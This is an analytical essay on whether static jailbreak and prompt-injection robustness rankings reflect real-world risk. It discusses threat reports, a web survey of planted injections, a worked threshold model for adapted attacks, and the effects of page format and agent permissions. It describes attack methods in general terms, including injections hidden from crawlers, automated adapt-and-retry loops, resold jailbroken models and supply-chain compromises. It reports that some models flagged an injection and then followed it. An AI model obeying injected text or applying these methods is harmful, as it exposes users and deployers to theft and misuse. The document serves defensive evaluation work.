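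Many people who misuse models don't need a jailbreak. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), its models consistently refused openly malicious requests, and the hackers OpenAI caught had mostly asked for things that looked innocent. Jailbreak rankings don't measure the risk from such requests, whether the attacks are static or adaptive.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and found 15,387 prompt injections, 95% of which came from just 54 templates. Many were placed by site owners trying to confuse or turn away the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. Google reported similar results from its own search in April 2026. It found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to promote businesses, and little sign of the advanced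 data-theft attacks that researchers had published in 2025. But malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Both searches started with known phrases, so they would have missed most injections with new wording, which partly explains the 95% figure. Neither search covered private email or most social media, and a site could also show an injection to AI agents but hide it from the crawler.

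Some evidence points to more capable attackers. SecurityBrief Asia, summarising a Google threat report from September 2026, describes software supply chain attacks that used prompt injection to influence how AI coding assistants and security scanners judged malicious code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt it until it went undetected. The group had automated the same loop of trying, observing and revising that an adaptive attack uses, though it was evading security products rather than a model's safety training.

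Attackers also share jailbreaks that work. The February 2026 issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that underground services resell access to jailbroken commercial models, so a customer can benefit from a jailbreak without understanding it.

All this evidence is thin. The companies mostly publish selected cases and don't say what share of all attempts used adapted attacks. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse. Developers also have an interest in reporting that their safeguards held. Most importantly, they can only report what they detected. For example, another Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse. It would miss anyone whose new jailbreak went unnoticed, while a well-known prompt copied from the internet is about the easiest attack to notice.

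### How common do adapted attacks have to be?

Suppose reused attacks succeed 1% of the time on model A and 4% on model B, while adapted attacks succeed 80% of the time on A and 30% on B. A static ranking would put A first. Let q be the share of attempts that use adapted attacks, and assume for now that it is the same for both models. The overall success rates are

A: 0.01(1 − q) + 0.80q = 0.01 + 0.79q

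B: 0.04(1 − q) + 0.30q = 0.04 + 0.26q

A is safer when its rate is lower:

0.01 + 0.79q < 0.04 + 0.26q

0.53q < 0.03

q < 0.0566

So A is the safer choice only while adapted attacks make up less than about 5.7% of attempts.

| Adapted attacks as a share of attempts | Success on A | Success on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| 5.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
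| 50% | 40.5% | 17.0% |

The threshold is low because A leads by only 3 points on reused attacks, while B leads by 50 on adapted ones. In general, if one model leads by r on reused attacks and the other by a on adapted attacks, the threshold is r/(r + a), or 3/53 here.

One person who adapts an attack can be enough to push q past the threshold, because q also counts attempts by people who copy the attack. Suppose 1,000 people each make one attempt and only one of them adapts an attack, so q is 0.1%. If that person publishes the attack and 60 of the others use it, q rises to 6.1% and B becomes the safer choice, at least until the developer blocks the attack.

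The threshold also depends on how much damage each kind of attack does. Someone who takes the trouble to adapt an attack probably wants something valuable. If a successful adapted attack does ten times as much damage as a successful reused one, A has the lower expected damage only when q is below about 0.6%.

The two models may also have different values of q. An attack on a popular model works against more companies, so attackers have more reason to adapt their attacks to that model. If adapted attacks make up 5% of attempts on A but only 1% on B, the overall rates are 5.0% for A and 4.3% for B. B is then safer, even though both shares are below 5.7%.

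A deployer can't tell from threat reports which side of the threshold they are on. Suppose a developer detects half of all reused attacks but only one adapted attack in 20. If 10% of all attacks are adapted, they will make up only about 1% of the attacks the developer detects. The report would therefore make A look like the safer choice even though B is safer.

### Which decisions can a static ranking support?

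Someone choosing a model for an agent that reads untrusted data can use a static ranking to shorten the list. If a model often fails against known attacks in a similar setting, better results on other attacks won't remove that weakness. To choose between the remaining models, the deployer needs adaptive tests of each one, preferably in a copy of the agent it plans to run. If one model does better against both kinds of attack, the deployer doesn't need to estimate q. Otherwise, it can work out the threshold for q and judge whether q is likely to exceed it. An agent that makes payments, or that anyone on the internet can probe, gives attackers more reason and more opportunity to adapt than one that summarises a company's own meeting notes.

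A deployer who can't run adaptive tests can look for someone else's results from such tests on the same models. If there are none, a large lead in a non-adaptive ranking is still some evidence that a model is more robust, but a three-point lead is very little.

Static attacks are much better suited to setting a minimum bar, as FAR.AI does with its Minimal Standard. Source bias does less harm here, because an attack that breaks a model exposes a real weakness no matter which model it was developed on. Source bias can still make the test too easy for some models, so the pool should contain attacks developed on many different models. Whoever sets the bar must also add new public attacks as they appear and decide which failures are serious enough to count. In proposing its own jailbreak framework, Anthropic notes that there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

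To track one model over time, testers need to rerun the old attacks and also search for new ones, with the same goals, budget and judge each time. Rerunning the old attacks takes little effort and shows whether a known weakness has returned. But if their success rate falls from 20% to 2% between two versions while a fresh search succeeds on 60% of goals for both, the developer has probably blocked the old attacks and changed little else.

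Risk to society is a different problem, because an attacker who wants help with a crime can choose which model to use. Suppose three models are equally useful for some harmful task and cost $50, $5,000 and $50,000 to jailbreak. Making the third model ten times as expensive to break doesn't reduce the risk, since the attacker will use the first. Assessing this risk requires knowing how hard it is to break the least robust model that is capable enough for the task, including open models whose safeguards anyone can remove. The average robustness of the models on a leaderboard is of little use for this, and the top model's robustness matters mainly if no less robust model can do the task.

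Some attackers use more than one model. Google Threat Intelligence Group found a China-linked group using software that pools accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, as one Chinese influence operator did. One refusal may therefore do little to stop an operation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user had also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

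The misuse cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 fit the same pattern. They involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and apart from one case of illicit copying, none involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. The stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos may be the reason. But attackers may also have got what they needed from the other models, and Fable 5 was available for only the last few months of the period the cases cover.

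### The system around the model

Changing how a model is used can affect its robustness more than switching to another model. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on 100 of the injections they had found, asking them to summarise the page containing each injection. They supplied each page in four formats and checked all 5,200 responses by hand.

| How the model received the page | Injections followed | Runs that ended in an error |
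|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot of the page's structure | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small open models followed 4.2% of the injections, large open models 1.2%, and medium-sized open models and closed models 0.6% each. If we exclude the small models, switching from plain text to a snapshot therefore made more difference than switching between classes of model. Khodayari and colleagues think the format matters because plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden on the page. Some formats also leave out parts of the page, so the model may never have seen certain injections, which protects a deployer just as well. Many runs failed because pages were too long for a model, but this explains only a little of the gap between formats. Without the failed runs, the rates for HTML and the full response are about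 1.4% and 0.3%. All of these injections were ordinary ones from the web, and someone who knew which format an agent used could write an attack to suit it.

An agent's permissions can matter even more, because they limit what a successful attack can do. Suppose injections succeed 1% of the time on one model and 5% on another. If the first model runs an agent that can send money, and each success costs $10,000, then 100 attempts cost $10,000 on average. If the second runs an agent that can only read documents, and each success costs $100, then 100 attempts cost $500 on average. The less robust model is the safer choice here, with one-twentieth of the expected loss, although its agent can't send money.

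A deployer's system prompt and filters also affect robustness. A customer who writes a different prompt may not get the protection that Anthropic's website instructions gave Claude Mythos 5.1, and adding LlamaGuard made Mistral 7B look more robust than an unfiltered Llama 2. Warnings from the model are not enough protection, because in six of Khodayari and colleagues' runs the model flagged the injection and then followed it.

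A ranking of models also leaves out attacks on the software that connects a model to other systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group considers leading models highly resistant to direct compromise but sees the software around them as a weak point. In early 2026, attackers used malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw agent to run unauthorised code on users' machines. In March, a criminal group claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a widely used program for connecting applications to several companies' models. A deployer that installed the compromised version could have had its passwords and keys stolen, whichever model it used.

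### How quickly a ranking goes out of date

Developers use the attacks they detect to improve their defences. After the China-linked group used a pretext to get past Gemini's refusal, Google strengthened the model and its filters against that kind of attack. Tests run before that change measured an earlier version of the system. Anthropic also invites researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, which should help it find and fix weaknesses after a ranking is published.

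A deployer may not notice when its model changes, because some model names always refer to the newest release. Google Threat Intelligence Group found such a name, ending in "latest", in experimental malware, where it kept the program working after Google retired older versions. A company that uses such a name for the same reason will eventually run a model it has never tested. Requesting a fixed version avoids this where the developer offers one, but the developer may still update the filters around the model.

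Old attacks can stay relevant for some time, particularly injections on web pages. Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies, from a year earlier, of pages that contained injections in October 2025. About 66% of the pages with a copy already contained an injection then. This figure probably overstates how long injections last, because a long-lived injection is more likely to be online on any given date. When the researchers revisited injections in the pages' ordinary HTML in January 2026, about a third had disappeared. A pool of real web injections would therefore probably remain a fair sample of the injections on web pages for months, even as it became a worse guide to what a capable attacker could do.

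Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection once and for all. A sensible deployer would repeat its tests whenever the model changes, the agent gets a new tool or permission, or someone publishes an attack that works on similar systems. It may have to test more often over time. The November issue of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are increasingly moving from basic prompting to teams of autonomous agents. If those agents become good at adapting attacks to particular models, the share of adapted attacks could pass a threshold like 5.7% even if the number of skilled attackers doesn't grow.
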